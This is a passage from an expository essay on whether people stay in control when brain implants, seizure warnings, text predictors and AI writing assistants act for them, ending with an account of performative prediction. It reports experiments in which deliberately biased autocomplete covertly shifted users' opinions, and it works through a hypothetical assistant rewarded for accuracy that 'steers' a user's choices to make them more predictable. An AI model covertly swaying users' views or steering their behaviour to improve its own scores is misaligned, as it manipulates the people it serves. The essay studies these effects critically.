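People felt in control in more than a third of the trials in which they had no effect on the cursor. They felt in control less often when their brain signals moved the cursor the wrong way. In those trials they caused the movement but could not use it to reach the target, because the researchers had told them to keep imagining the hand that the arrow indicated.

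Participants seem to have judged by where the cursor went. Whether the link was normal, swapped or random, they were about equally likely to say yes or no when the cursor had moved in the right direction for 62% to 68% of the trial. How accurately the software had read their brain signals explained almost none of the remaining differences. But individuals varied widely in the random trials, so some people may be much easier to mislead than others.

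Other researchers have used this illusion deliberately. *Mine Works Better* summarises a study in which people rated their control over a robotic avatar at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded to 80% of their attempts, and at 4.6 when researchers added false successes to bring the rate to 90%. In another study, flattering feedback helped people who were bad at producing the right brain signals, but those who were already good at it got worse. A user who takes credit for the machine's successes may have less reason to keep up the skill, although people who do unusually well at first tend to do less well later anyway.

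Smith, by contrast, did not feel that she had played the notes, even though the piano played the ones she meant to play. If people judged only by results, she should have felt in control. Timing probably explains why she did not. Evans and colleagues tested only late cursor responses, and delays of up to a second made no detectable difference. When a note sounds before the player has tried to play it, she has made no attempt to connect it with. People may notice a device that acts before they do more readily than one that corrects what they have already begun.

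Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, compared a brain-controlled robotic hand with a real one. In the first of their two studies, 27 people pressed a key with their own finger and estimated the delay before a tone sounded. They then did the same with the robotic hand, which pressed the key when they imagined moving their right hand. After each robotic press, they rated from 0 to 10 to what extent the hand had moved by their own will.

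The ratings were fairly good evidence of actual control. People whose brain signals the software classified more accurately felt more in control, even though nobody had told them their accuracy scores. The time estimates were less informative. On average they did not differ between the real hand and the robotic one, and Caspar and colleagues concluded that feedback from the muscles is not the most important source of the sense of agency.

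That average combines two differences in opposite directions. At the shortest delay, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic hand. At the longest, they estimated 624 with their own hand and 541 with the robotic hand. Their estimates therefore varied less with the actual delay when they used the robotic hand. Either tiredness or a change in agency could explain this. Participants always used the robotic hand second, and rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10 afterwards, compared with 3.1 after using their own hand. The average difference of zero is thus weak evidence that the two hands felt the same.

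Users' ratings can measure how well a device works for someone who is controlling it, as they did for Caspar and colleagues. They are much less reliable for determining whether the person is controlling it at all, because someone may be just as satisfied when the assistant reaches the right result without them.

### What patients did with seizure warnings

A seizure warning is meant to alert patients before they know a seizure is coming. The first trial of an implant that predicts seizures took place at three hospitals in Australia, with 15 people whose epilepsy did not respond well enough to drugs. *Impact of brain computer interfaces on human identity*, published in AANS Neurosurgeon, identifies the system as the Seizure Advisory System, developed by the company NeuroVista.

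Surgeons placed two leads, each with eight electrical contacts, on the surface of the brain. Wires ran through the neck to a unit under the collarbone, which sent data to a handheld device. The researchers recorded each patient's brain activity, then built an algorithm for that patient to detect patterns thought to come before a seizure. When it detected them, lights and sounds alerted the patient, who could then take medication or go somewhere safe.

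Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Four said the device had given them more control or confidence. One man felt able to "push on" with activities such as cricket. Patient 6, a woman, said she could now bake and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She came to see the device as part of herself, saying "it became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

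Patient 3 had a very different experience. She had coped with epilepsy partly by pretending it didn't exist. The device was "always beeping and always red", and she said it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed again. Before the implant she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time.

The interviews are better evidence of what the warnings meant to these patients than of what the warnings changed. Gilbert and colleagues point out that first-person accounts cannot establish whether someone's sense of control is accurate, and that six people cannot represent patients in general. If the patients had kept a diary of what they did each day, starting in the months before the warnings began and continuing afterward, the researchers could have compared the two periods, although the patients were also recovering from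 surgery and getting used to the implant.

Greater confidence can also bring new risks. Patient 6 said that with the device she felt "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible distortion of her abilities. An invented patient shows how this could matter. She has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a seizure during any given bath, so she bathes alone only ten times a year. Her new device warns her of four seizures in five, and she stays out of the bath when it does. Each bath is now five times safer. But if she starts to bathe alone 300 times a year, her expected number of seizures in the bath rises from 0.01 to 0.06 a year:

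before: 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

after: 300 × 1/5,000 = 0.06

She may reasonably think the freedom is worth it. To decide well, she needs to know how often the device misses a seizure, and she can't learn that from feeling more in control.

### Whether such implants threaten autonomy

Gilbert raised the problem of over-reliance in his 2015 paper on predictive implants, which drew on an interview with one trial patient. The man said the device gave him more control over his life. Gilbert doubted that this was enough, because patients cannot control what the device predicts. They may also become passive, stop noticing other signs that would guide them just as well, and lose track of the difference between the device's advice and their own decisions.

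One reply is that Gilbert confused autonomy with authenticity. On this view, autonomy is the ability to govern oneself and reflect on one's choices, and a patient who can plan around seizures has more of it. The implant may instead disturb the patient's sense of who they are, especially if they have lived with epilepsy so long that it has become part of their identity. That disturbance need not be permanent, since identities change all the time and therapy after surgery could help the patient adapt. Even on this view, part of Gilbert's worry remains, because a patient with a false sense of security might take risks they would once have avoided.

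The distinction fits some of the later interviews. Patient 6 gained control and also felt that she had become a different person. Patient 3's trouble was partly about identity too, because the warnings kept reminding her of an illness that she had left out of her self-image. But she also complained directly about control. For her, a threat to authenticity seems to have become a threat to autonomy, because a patient who is too distressed to decide what to do has lost some ability to govern herself.

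In a second paper from the same year, *Are Predictive Brain Implants an indispensable feature of autonomy?*, Gilbert and Cook (2015) used interviews with implanted patients to argue almost the opposite of Gilbert's first position. They concluded that such devices are an indispensable feature of autonomy rather than a threat to it, because a person who might have a seizure at any moment cannot plan freely, and a warning restores some of that freedom.

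"Indispensable" is too strong for the six patients in the 2017 paper. Patient 4 ignored the device and kept doing "my own thing", so evidently could make decisions without it. The device made things worse for Patient 3. The paper is accordingly more cautious. It recommends preparing patients for changes in how they see themselves, and says it may be acceptable to exclude people who struggle with their self-image from experimental trials. The interviews support the narrower claim that a forecast adds to a patient's autonomy if the patient can do something useful with it and can cope with hearing it.

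Evidence from another kind of implant seems more reassuring. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a system that detects abnormal brain activity in people with epilepsy and responds with electrical stimulation. Researchers followed 12 patients and their family caregivers for two years and found that neither group saw a change in the patients' personality or sense of self.

This does not contradict what happened to Patient 3. If one patient in six reacted as she did, a group of 12 would include nobody like her about 11% of the time. If the true figure is one in 15, that rises to about 44%. The implants also work differently, since the stimulating implant treats the patient without requiring a decision each time, while the warning system kept interrupting Patient 3 with news about her illness and left her to deal with it.

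An implant that acts by itself may therefore disturb its user less than one that leaves the decision to them. That would be a good reason for some patients to prefer it, provided they agreed to it in advance and could change it later. But their peace of mind would not show that they were still in control. The patients in the two-year study kept the same personality while a machine repeatedly made treatment decisions for them, and asking about their personality would not reveal that they had handed over those decisions.

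## How suggested words change what people write and think

A text predictor gives the user more control than an implant that treats a seizure or a robot arm that pulls towards a cup, because it adds nothing to the page until the user accepts a suggestion, and the user can always type something else. But typing something else takes more effort than accepting, and the user can't unread a suggestion.

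### How a predictor ranks its suggestions

Most new text predictors use a language model, a program that takes the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words.) After "see you", it might give "tomorrow" a probability of 0.3, "soon" 0.2 and "at" 0.1. The software can list the likeliest words in order, or keep going word by word until it has a phrase. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words:

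probability of "at noon" = probability of "at" after "see you" × probability of "noon" after "see you at"

The longer a suggestion is, the less likely it is to match what the user was going to write. Suppose the software has an 80% chance of matching each word. Its chance of matching eight words in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and for 24 words it is about 0.5%. Someone who accepts a long suggestion has therefore almost certainly accepted wording they would not have written, though they may have meant much the same thing.

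What makes such a suggestion attractive is the time it saves:

time saved by accepting = time to type the words − time to read the suggestion and accept it

People who speak through a communication device produce about 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech, according to *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025). At 15 words a minute, the last ten words of a sentence take 40 seconds. If reading and accepting a suggestion takes three seconds, typing one's own words takes 37 seconds longer. For someone who types 60 words a minute, it takes seven seconds longer. The slower typist therefore has reason to accept suggestions further from what they meant.

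In his later years, the physicist Stephen Hawking chose letters by moving a cheek muscle to stop a cursor that travelled across an on-screen keyboard. His word predictor was trained on his books and lectures, so when he selected "the" it offered "black", and after "black" it offered "hole". He could write the whole phrase without spelling any of it, but he had to spell out a more unusual word letter by letter.

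### Ten months with a personal predictor

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, lost the ability to speak at 15 because of a neuro-motor disease. He types on his phone in large letters and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he trained a predictor on his own conversations and then used it every day.

From November 2024 to May 2025, an app recorded 19,764 messages that he typed to people face to face. The researchers cut each message after every word and trained GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to supply the rest. "Hello, how are you?" became three examples, beginning "hello,", "hello, how" and "hello, how are". The trained model was 81% accurate on its training examples and 40% accurate on examples the researchers had held back.

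Weinberg then used the model from June to August 2025. Whenever he finished a word, a suggested continuation appeared after it, and he could accept all of it or only the first few words. The model's input included the message he was typing but nothing that he or anyone else had said before it.

He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. The average was 7.5 accepted words. If his messages were as long as in the first seven months, the model supplied about 2% of his words. But its share varied greatly with the situation:

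| Situation | What he accepted |
|---|---|
| More than two hours at an airport, late for a flight | None of 130 suggestions |
| Helping a friend to debug code | Two suggestions, five words in all, with 738 rejected |
| A meeting at a technology company's research lab | Nine suggestions in full, 74 words in all |
| Explaining his research to a Venezuelan he had just met | 17 of the 25 words in one message |

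The model helped most when he talked about his work, and he began to plan around this. Once, when someone asked about his research on an underground train with no signal, he waited to type his answer until the next station, where the phone reconnected and the model supplied the explanation. Counting accepted words does not capture this change in his behaviour.

In 114 of the 153 cases, he accepted every word the model offered. Weinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the model closely matched what he intended to say, but one of his own examples is evidence against this. When he was describing a study of a person with cerebral palsy, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not initially intended to say this, but it was accurate and he accepted it, and the log records it as a complete success.

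The model also reflected some sides of him more than others. He began muting himself before the model existed, because he knew it would learn from what he typed. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. With close friends he sometimes caught himself thinking, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour off the record.

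Before training, he took out messages he did not want to disclose, and an automatic filter removed 269 more for offensive language. This was partly a way to stay in control, since he did not trust the model to judge when a dark joke was acceptable and kept those jokes for himself. Removing the messages also skewed the suggestions towards a better-behaved version of him.

The model reproduced other traits strongly. It mixed Spanish and English as Weinberg does and used Argentine slang with two old classmates. When he was describing a pizza crust, it suggested "doradito", a word for "golden". He says he would have used exactly that word, although it appeared nowhere in his training data. The model must have drawn on what it had already learned about how Argentines talk. This worked because Weinberg talks that way too. The model might offer a stereotype to someone less typical of their background.

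The model also suggested text about his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics or chatting about the weekend. It completed a story about his family with details he had mentioned only once or twice. Because people read his screen as he types, they sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

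Over time, Weinberg noticed the model pulling him towards familiar patterns and vocabulary. Yet his diary ratings of his control over how the app represented his voice averaged 3.9 out of 5. The study cannot show how strong the pull was because its only baseline is the first seven months, when the recording had already changed how he talked. Turning suggestions off on randomly chosen days, which the app allowed, would have provided a better comparison.

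The low acceptance rate may not apply to other users either. Weinberg designed the app himself. Without suggestions he averaged 31 words a minute, about twice the usual speed for people who use such devices. With them he averaged 42, though his speed varied widely and he chose when to use the suggestions. A slower typist would save more time with each suggestion and probably accept more of them.

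### Giving up authorship to be on time

A joke is no longer funny if it arrives 40 seconds late, so Weinberg and colleagues used jokes in a 2025 study to test how much control people would give up for speed. Five people who use communication devices tried up to four interfaces that wrote jokes during a conversation. One interface let them pick the remarks they wanted to joke about, two worked from keywords, and the fourth, Full-auto, simply offered a joke.

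Participants thought the first interface matched their intentions best, but none rated it helpful for making jokes. Full-auto gave them the least control, yet all four people who tried it rated its effectiveness and helpfulness as neutral or better. In earlier research without time pressure, users of such devices were reluctant to let AI make decisions for them.

When the researcher asked one participant what she thought of pineapple on pizza, she let Full-auto answer. It compared the taste to a "funky dance party in your mouth" and called it strangely delicious. She may have agreed, or liked the joke enough not to mind. When the researchers asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she said it had matched them "and also influenced it".

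Others did more of the writing themselves. One man ignored Full-auto's suggestions and typed everything himself, possibly because his eye-controlled keyboard covered them. Another participant asked for a new joke at least 24 times, edited and used three, and wrote the rest themselves.

With so few people, the ratings show only that some users will make this trade. The conversations were role-play with a researcher, so nobody faced lasting consequences for expressing an opinion the software had supplied. Full-auto also needed the fewest clicks, which mattered a lot to participants who operated the software with a joystick, their eyes or a researcher's hands. They may have given up authorship to reduce physical work as much as to improve timing.

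### When a human helper wrote the messages

All these users could write without the predictor, but users of facilitated communication, a much older form of assistance, often could not write on their own. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher in Australia, developed the method in the 1970s for people with little or no speech. A helper, called a facilitator, supported the user's hand or arm while the user pointed to letters or typed. People who had never spoken seemed to produce sentences and even long reports. The method reached the United States in the late 1980s, and many families and professionals there adopted it for people with autism.

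Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State were among those who believed the messages were genuine. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested 12 people there, the most competent users in its autism programme, with nine of their helpers, and expected to find at least some evidence for this belief.

The user looked at a picture of a familiar object and typed its name. In some trials the helper saw no picture. In others the helper saw either the same picture as the user or a different one. When the pictures differed, the only correct names typed were for the helper's picture. If the user saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the answer might be "cup" but was never "key".

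According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a critic's account of the test, judges found no answer that clearly matched the user's own picture in 180 trials, presumably not counting those in which the helper saw the same picture. The result devastated the helpers, who had no idea they were choosing the words.

More practice did not help. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before they tried the method, when they began it and after 20 hours of training. Some helpers reported new abilities in the people they helped during training. But when the helpers could not see or hear the questions, none of the 21 showed any unexpected ability to read, write or communicate.

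By 2014, 27 studies had compared trials in which the helper knew the relevant information with trials in which the helper did not. *Facilitated Communication and Authorship* (Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues, 2014) reviewed these and other controlled tests and concluded that the helpers were the authors. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, rejects facilitated communication and lists its harms, including false allegations of sexual abuse.

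The method still has defenders. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) argues that users contribute a style of their own. Even if they do, that style does not show who chose the content, which is what the picture test measured. Professional bodies still warn against the method, and *Whose Voice Is It?*, on a site run by critics of the method, cites a statement from 2026.

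The helpers were probably sincere, and laboratory experiments suggest how they could write a message without knowing it. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) first asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students still got 82% of the easy questions right, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Their knowledge affected their answers even though they were trying not to use it.

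In a later experiment, 19 students rested two fingers on "yes" and "no" keys. A partner's fingers lay on top, and the students tried to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner was working with the researchers and never heard the questions. The students answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. They gave the partner 36% of the credit on average, and every student gave some, although the partner had no influence on the answers.

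Wegner and colleagues then showed 66 students a film that either promoted or debunked facilitated communication. Students who saw the promotional film gave the partner 41% of the credit for the answers, compared with 24% among those who saw the debunking film. The film made no difference to how many questions they answered correctly, and the answers still came from what the students knew.

### The same test for a language model

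The picture test is still useful for measuring how much of a message's content came from the model, even though a language model doesn't touch the user's arm and Weinberg plainly writes his own messages. The test works because the helper and the user have different information. If both knew the same thing, a correct message could have come from either.

Suppose people describe photographs to a friend with the help of a predictor. On randomly chosen trials, researchers give the predictor a caption for a slightly different photograph, in which the black umbrella is red. People mistakenly mention a red umbrella in 3 of 100 descriptions when they write without suggestions, and in 15 of 100 when the predictor has the wrong caption. The difference, 12 in 100, is the predictor's influence on that detail.

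The photographs in the test would have to be new to both the user and the model. A model trained on the user's old messages already contains much of what the user knows, so a good suggestion about the user's family or job wouldn't show who supplied the idea. The test would matter most for people who write very slowly, because the model may supply most of their words and a listener has little besides those words to judge by.

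Users describing a photograph can look at it again to check for an umbrella, but they will find it harder to notice when a suggestion departs from their opinion, especially one they are still forming. Researchers can test for this influence by giving the model an opinion regardless of what the user thinks, then seeing whose opinion the user ends up expressing.

### Autocomplete with an opinion

In 2020, Kenneth Arnold and colleagues found that people who captioned images with predictive text wrote shorter captions, with fewer words the software had not predicted. Maurice Jakesch later studied the effect on opinions by asking more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing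 with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two more experiments on a total of 2,582 participants, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

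In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The suggestions were about 24 words long, and participants could press tab to add one to their essay. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

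People who wrote with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the scale as 1 for "no", 3 for "not sure" and 5 for "yes". An average difference of half a point could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable, or that one person in four moved two points, from leaning against testing to leaning towards it, while the rest did not move.

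The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. But people read the list once, before they began writing, while the autocomplete kept making suggestions as they worked out what to say. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of writing with the AI from the effect of seeing its arguments repeatedly while deciding what to say.

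The second experiment had 1,097 participants and measured their opinions weeks before they wrote. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. For example, if a participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the AI might suggest adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

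Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, and the control group did not, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to have existed from the start. A general political drift cannot explain the result either, because some suggestions leaned left and others right.

### People who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of its words. Their opinions shifted too, according to Dolan and to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. If so, a company that counts only accepted suggestions will miss part of its assistant's influence. In Weinberg's case, it would miss any influence the assistant had in the 97.7% of messages where he accepted nothing.

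The finding that attitudes shifted even among participants who accepted no suggestions is less secure than the main one. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which may mean only that the average included them. An average shift of 0.45 points could result from a shift of about 0.64 points among the 70% who accepted at least one suggestion and no shift among the rest. According to the news reports, the participants who accepted none did shift, but the reports give no separate figure for them.

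Those people also chose to reject the suggestions, so they are not a random sample. Many may have rejected them because they disliked standardised tests. In that case, comparing them with the whole control group would understate how much their views had changed. Others may have been fast typists who barely looked at the screen. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing everyone the same suggestions but disabling the tab key for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

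A writer can reject suggested words and still adopt the idea behind them. Someone might read a suggestion about fairness in admissions, decline it, and then make the same point in their own words, much as the people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* used suggestions as templates. A researcher who checked only the log of accepted suggestions would count the essay as wholly independent.

### Awareness and warnings

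Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. Most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. People who have come to share a view are more likely to find it balanced, which may partly explain why they rated the suggestions so favorably. Asking people who have already used an assistant whether it is biased is therefore a poor test.

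In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the advance warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The warnings may still have had a smaller benefit. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants about equally among those who wrote alone, those who wrote with suggestions but no warning, those warned beforehand and those told afterwards, each group had about 270 people. With groups of that size, the study would probably detect the effect of a warning that removed most of the shift, but could easily miss the effect of one that removed a quarter of it.

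The warning may have failed because it gave people no alternative to the suggestions. A participant who knows that the AI favours one side still sees that side's arguments on the screen and has to think of opposing ones without help. Williams-Ceci suspects that people may need help at the moment they see a biased suggestion. Naaman uses AI only after he has written down his own thoughts, so he knows the original idea was his.

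### Why opinions might follow the words

The experiments were not designed to identify the cause of the shift. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possibilities. People who have written something they don't quite believe may feel uncomfortable and adjust their stated opinion to match, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. They may instead work out what they think from what they wrote, as in self-perception theory. Or, in what Williams-Ceci called biased scanning, the suggestions may keep one side's arguments in people's minds, so those arguments come up first when someone asks for their opinion.

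The first two explanations require that people wrote something more one-sided than they would have alone, while biased scanning requires only that they read the suggestions and thought about them. A shift among people who accepted no suggestions would fit biased scanning best, unless they had put the AI's points into their own words. Comparing their essays with the control group's would help show whether they had done so.

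How long the shift in opinion should last depends on its cause. It may fade within days if certain arguments were merely fresh in people's memory, but people who have concluded that they support standardised testing may keep that view. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so they don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

### From the experiments to everyday assistants

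The researchers biased the AI on purpose, so the half-point shift is evidence of what an opinionated assistant can do rather than what Gmail does. The participants were also writing short essays online for a study, and people might be easier to sway on an assigned topic than on one they care enough to raise themselves.

Naaman worries that even a small shift in opinion could matter because millions of people use the same models. He told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania might be enough to change the result of an election. That is reasonable for close elections, but the experiments measured answers on a five-point scale just after participants wrote an essay, and many people whose answers move half a point will still vote the same way.

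A personal predictor also differs from the AI in these experiments, which pushed a fixed opinion whatever the participant believed. A model trained on someone's own messages would mostly suggest what that person already thinks. If reading and writing one-sided text moves people in the direction of the text, such a model would tend to strengthen their existing opinions. Half a group might become firmer supporters of the death penalty and the other half firmer opponents, leaving the group's average unchanged. To detect this, researchers would have to measure each person's opinion before and after, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in their second experiment, and look at how far people moved from the middle of the scale.

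## How a forecast about a person can make itself true

A predictor that learns from someone's messages, and also helps write them, learns partly from its own influence. Economists worried about this kind of loop long before such software existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a 1954 answer from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who separated private predictions, which affect nobody, from public ones, and asked "under what conditions will a public prediction, although it influences behavior, still be confirmed?"

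Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even after people react to it, as long as their response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes behaviour jump. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner or towards the underdog.

Let p be the forecast that people see, as a probability between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be how often the event happens once they have seen it. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Since R(p) must also lie between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is zero or more when p = 0 and zero or less when p = 1. If R is continuous, R(p) − p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct even though everyone has seen it.

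Suppose an assistant tells its user, before each invitation, how likely they are to accept it. This invented user tends to go along with the forecast:

probability of saying yes = 0.3 + 0.5p

A user accepts 30% of invitations when the assistant shows a 0% forecast of acceptance and 80% when it shows 100%, and the rate rises linearly in between. Only a forecast of 60% comes true, because 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 60%. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, because events with a forecast of 60% happen 60% of the time. Showing it also doubles the user's acceptance rate compared with the 30% under a forecast of 0%.

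The doubling does not exactly measure the assistant's influence, because it compares the user with someone who reads "0%" rather than someone who reads no forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the standard mathematical framework leaves out the case in which no model is in use, and so cannot define the effect of introducing one. The formula fits equally well whether the user would accept 50% of invitations without the assistant, which makes its influence 10 percentage points, or 30%, which makes it 30 points.

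### What happens when the company retrains

A company doesn't know the formula, so it might retrain the assistant on what the user does. Suppose the assistant first shows a forecast of 0. The user accepts 30% of invitations, so the retrained assistant shows 0.3. The user now accepts 45%, so the next version shows 0.45, and the one after that 0.525. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6, where the forecast settles. To the company, the user's tastes seem to drift for a while and then stop changing.

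Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this process into a general form. They write θ for the numbers that define a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. In the example, θ is just the forecast p, and D(θ) is the mix of yeses and noes that follows. A loss function measures how wrong the model is in each case. The average loss, which they call the performative risk, is then:

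performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed and changes only the model. Here θ appears twice, so changing the model also changes the data used to evaluate it.

A model is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model would have a lower loss. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data produced by using such a model gives no reason to change it.

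Whether retraining reaches such a point depends mainly on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with a number called the sensitivity, s:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ s × distance between θ and θ′

The distance on the left is the "earth mover's distance", which is how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Their theorem also needs two facts about the loss function. It must curve upwards by at least some amount γ, so that there is a single best model for any fixed data. And its slope must not change too fast when the model or the data change, with β as the limit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model whenever

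s < γ/β

If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the choice (1 for yes, 0 for no), then β and γ are both 2 and the condition becomes s < 1. The invented user has s = 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

Repeated retraining can also settle on a stable forecast when people move away from what is predicted. If p is the forecast probability that a user will say yes, a mildly contrary user might say yes with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. Starting from 0.8, retraining moves the forecast to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55 before it settles at about 0.53. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives medical examples of outcomes moving towards and away from a forecast. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the forecast come true. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in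 hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps them out. These forecasts affect patients through what doctors do, whereas the assistant gives its forecast directly to the person whose choice it predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 1 when the forecast is below a half and always 0 otherwise. A user like this always gives the answer the assistant rates as less likely. The retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is wrong every time. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument doesn't apply to this user either, because the user's response is not continuous.

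Calibration is possible even for this contrary user. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always be calibrated to within a small error, however abruptly people's behaviour changes with the forecast. Here, the assistant could choose at random between a forecast just below a half and one just above it. The user would then say yes half the time, which is close to both forecasts.

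### Why the calibrated forecast may not be the most accurate

Calibration is only one measure of a good forecast. In the example where the user says yes with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, the average squared error works out at 0.30 − 0.10p, so it keeps falling as the forecast rises:

| Forecast shown | How often the user says yes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
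| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

The forecast with the smallest error is 1, a certain yes. It is badly calibrated, because the user still declines one invitation in five. But it has made the user more predictable, since someone who accepts 80% of invitations is easier to forecast than someone who accepts 60%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest performative risk performatively optimal, and show that it is not always the stable one.

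Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to lower a forecast's error. Learning fits people's present behaviour better, and steering changes their behaviour so that it is easier to predict. If the assistant changes its forecast from 0.6 to 1, its error on the user's existing choices rises from 0.24 to 0.40. The user then says yes more often, which brings the error down to 0.20. This improvement comes entirely from steering. Plain retraining would never produce it, because retraining treats the latest data as fixed, but a system rewarded for its accuracy after release could.

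Another theorem by Perdomo and colleagues shows that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity, s. For squared error and a yes-or-no choice like this one, the two forecasts can differ by at most s. In the example, that limit is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. If the user's sensitivity were 0.05, the gap could be no more than 0.05, and a company would lose little by ignoring it.

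At the other extreme, a user does exactly what the forecast implies, so R(p) = p. Every forecast is then perfectly calibrated. If the assistant shows 0.5, the user says yes at random half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible for this user. If it shows 0 or 1, the error is zero. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every calibration test and still have the largest error of any available forecast. He adds that someone who saw only the resulting data might think the model was not influencing anybody and was "just a great predictor".

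### When the starting point decides the outcome

With a sensitivity below 1, the user in the example ends up at 0.6 wherever the assistant starts. A stronger response can remove that guarantee. Suppose a user takes little notice of small differences between forecasts near 0 or 1 but responds strongly to differences around a half:

probability of saying yes = 0.1 + 0.8 × (3p² − 2p³)

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve. It is steepest at p = 0.5, where a rise of one point in the forecast raises the chance of a yes by 1.2 points. Three forecasts now come true: about 0.15, exactly 0.5 and about 0.85. Which of them the user gets depends on the first forecast:

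| Round of retraining | Forecast if the assistant starts at 0.4 | Forecast if it starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The same person ends up accepting either 15% or 85% of invitations. In both cases the forecast is calibrated and further retraining changes nothing. A company that compared the two records would conclude that they came from different customers, one who likes going out and one who prefers to stay in.

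The middle forecast, 0.5, meets the definition of performative stability, but an assistant would stay there only if it started exactly there. Any small error near 0.5 grows by about a fifth each round, and chance could easily cause one. Suppose the assistant shows 0.5 for the first 20 invitations and then retrains on the answers. There is about a 25% chance that the user accepts eight or fewer, which would lower the forecast to 0.4 or less. With plenty of data in the later rounds, it would then fall to 0.15. The first forecast might also be based on other customers' behavior, in which case a new user could end up with habits like theirs.

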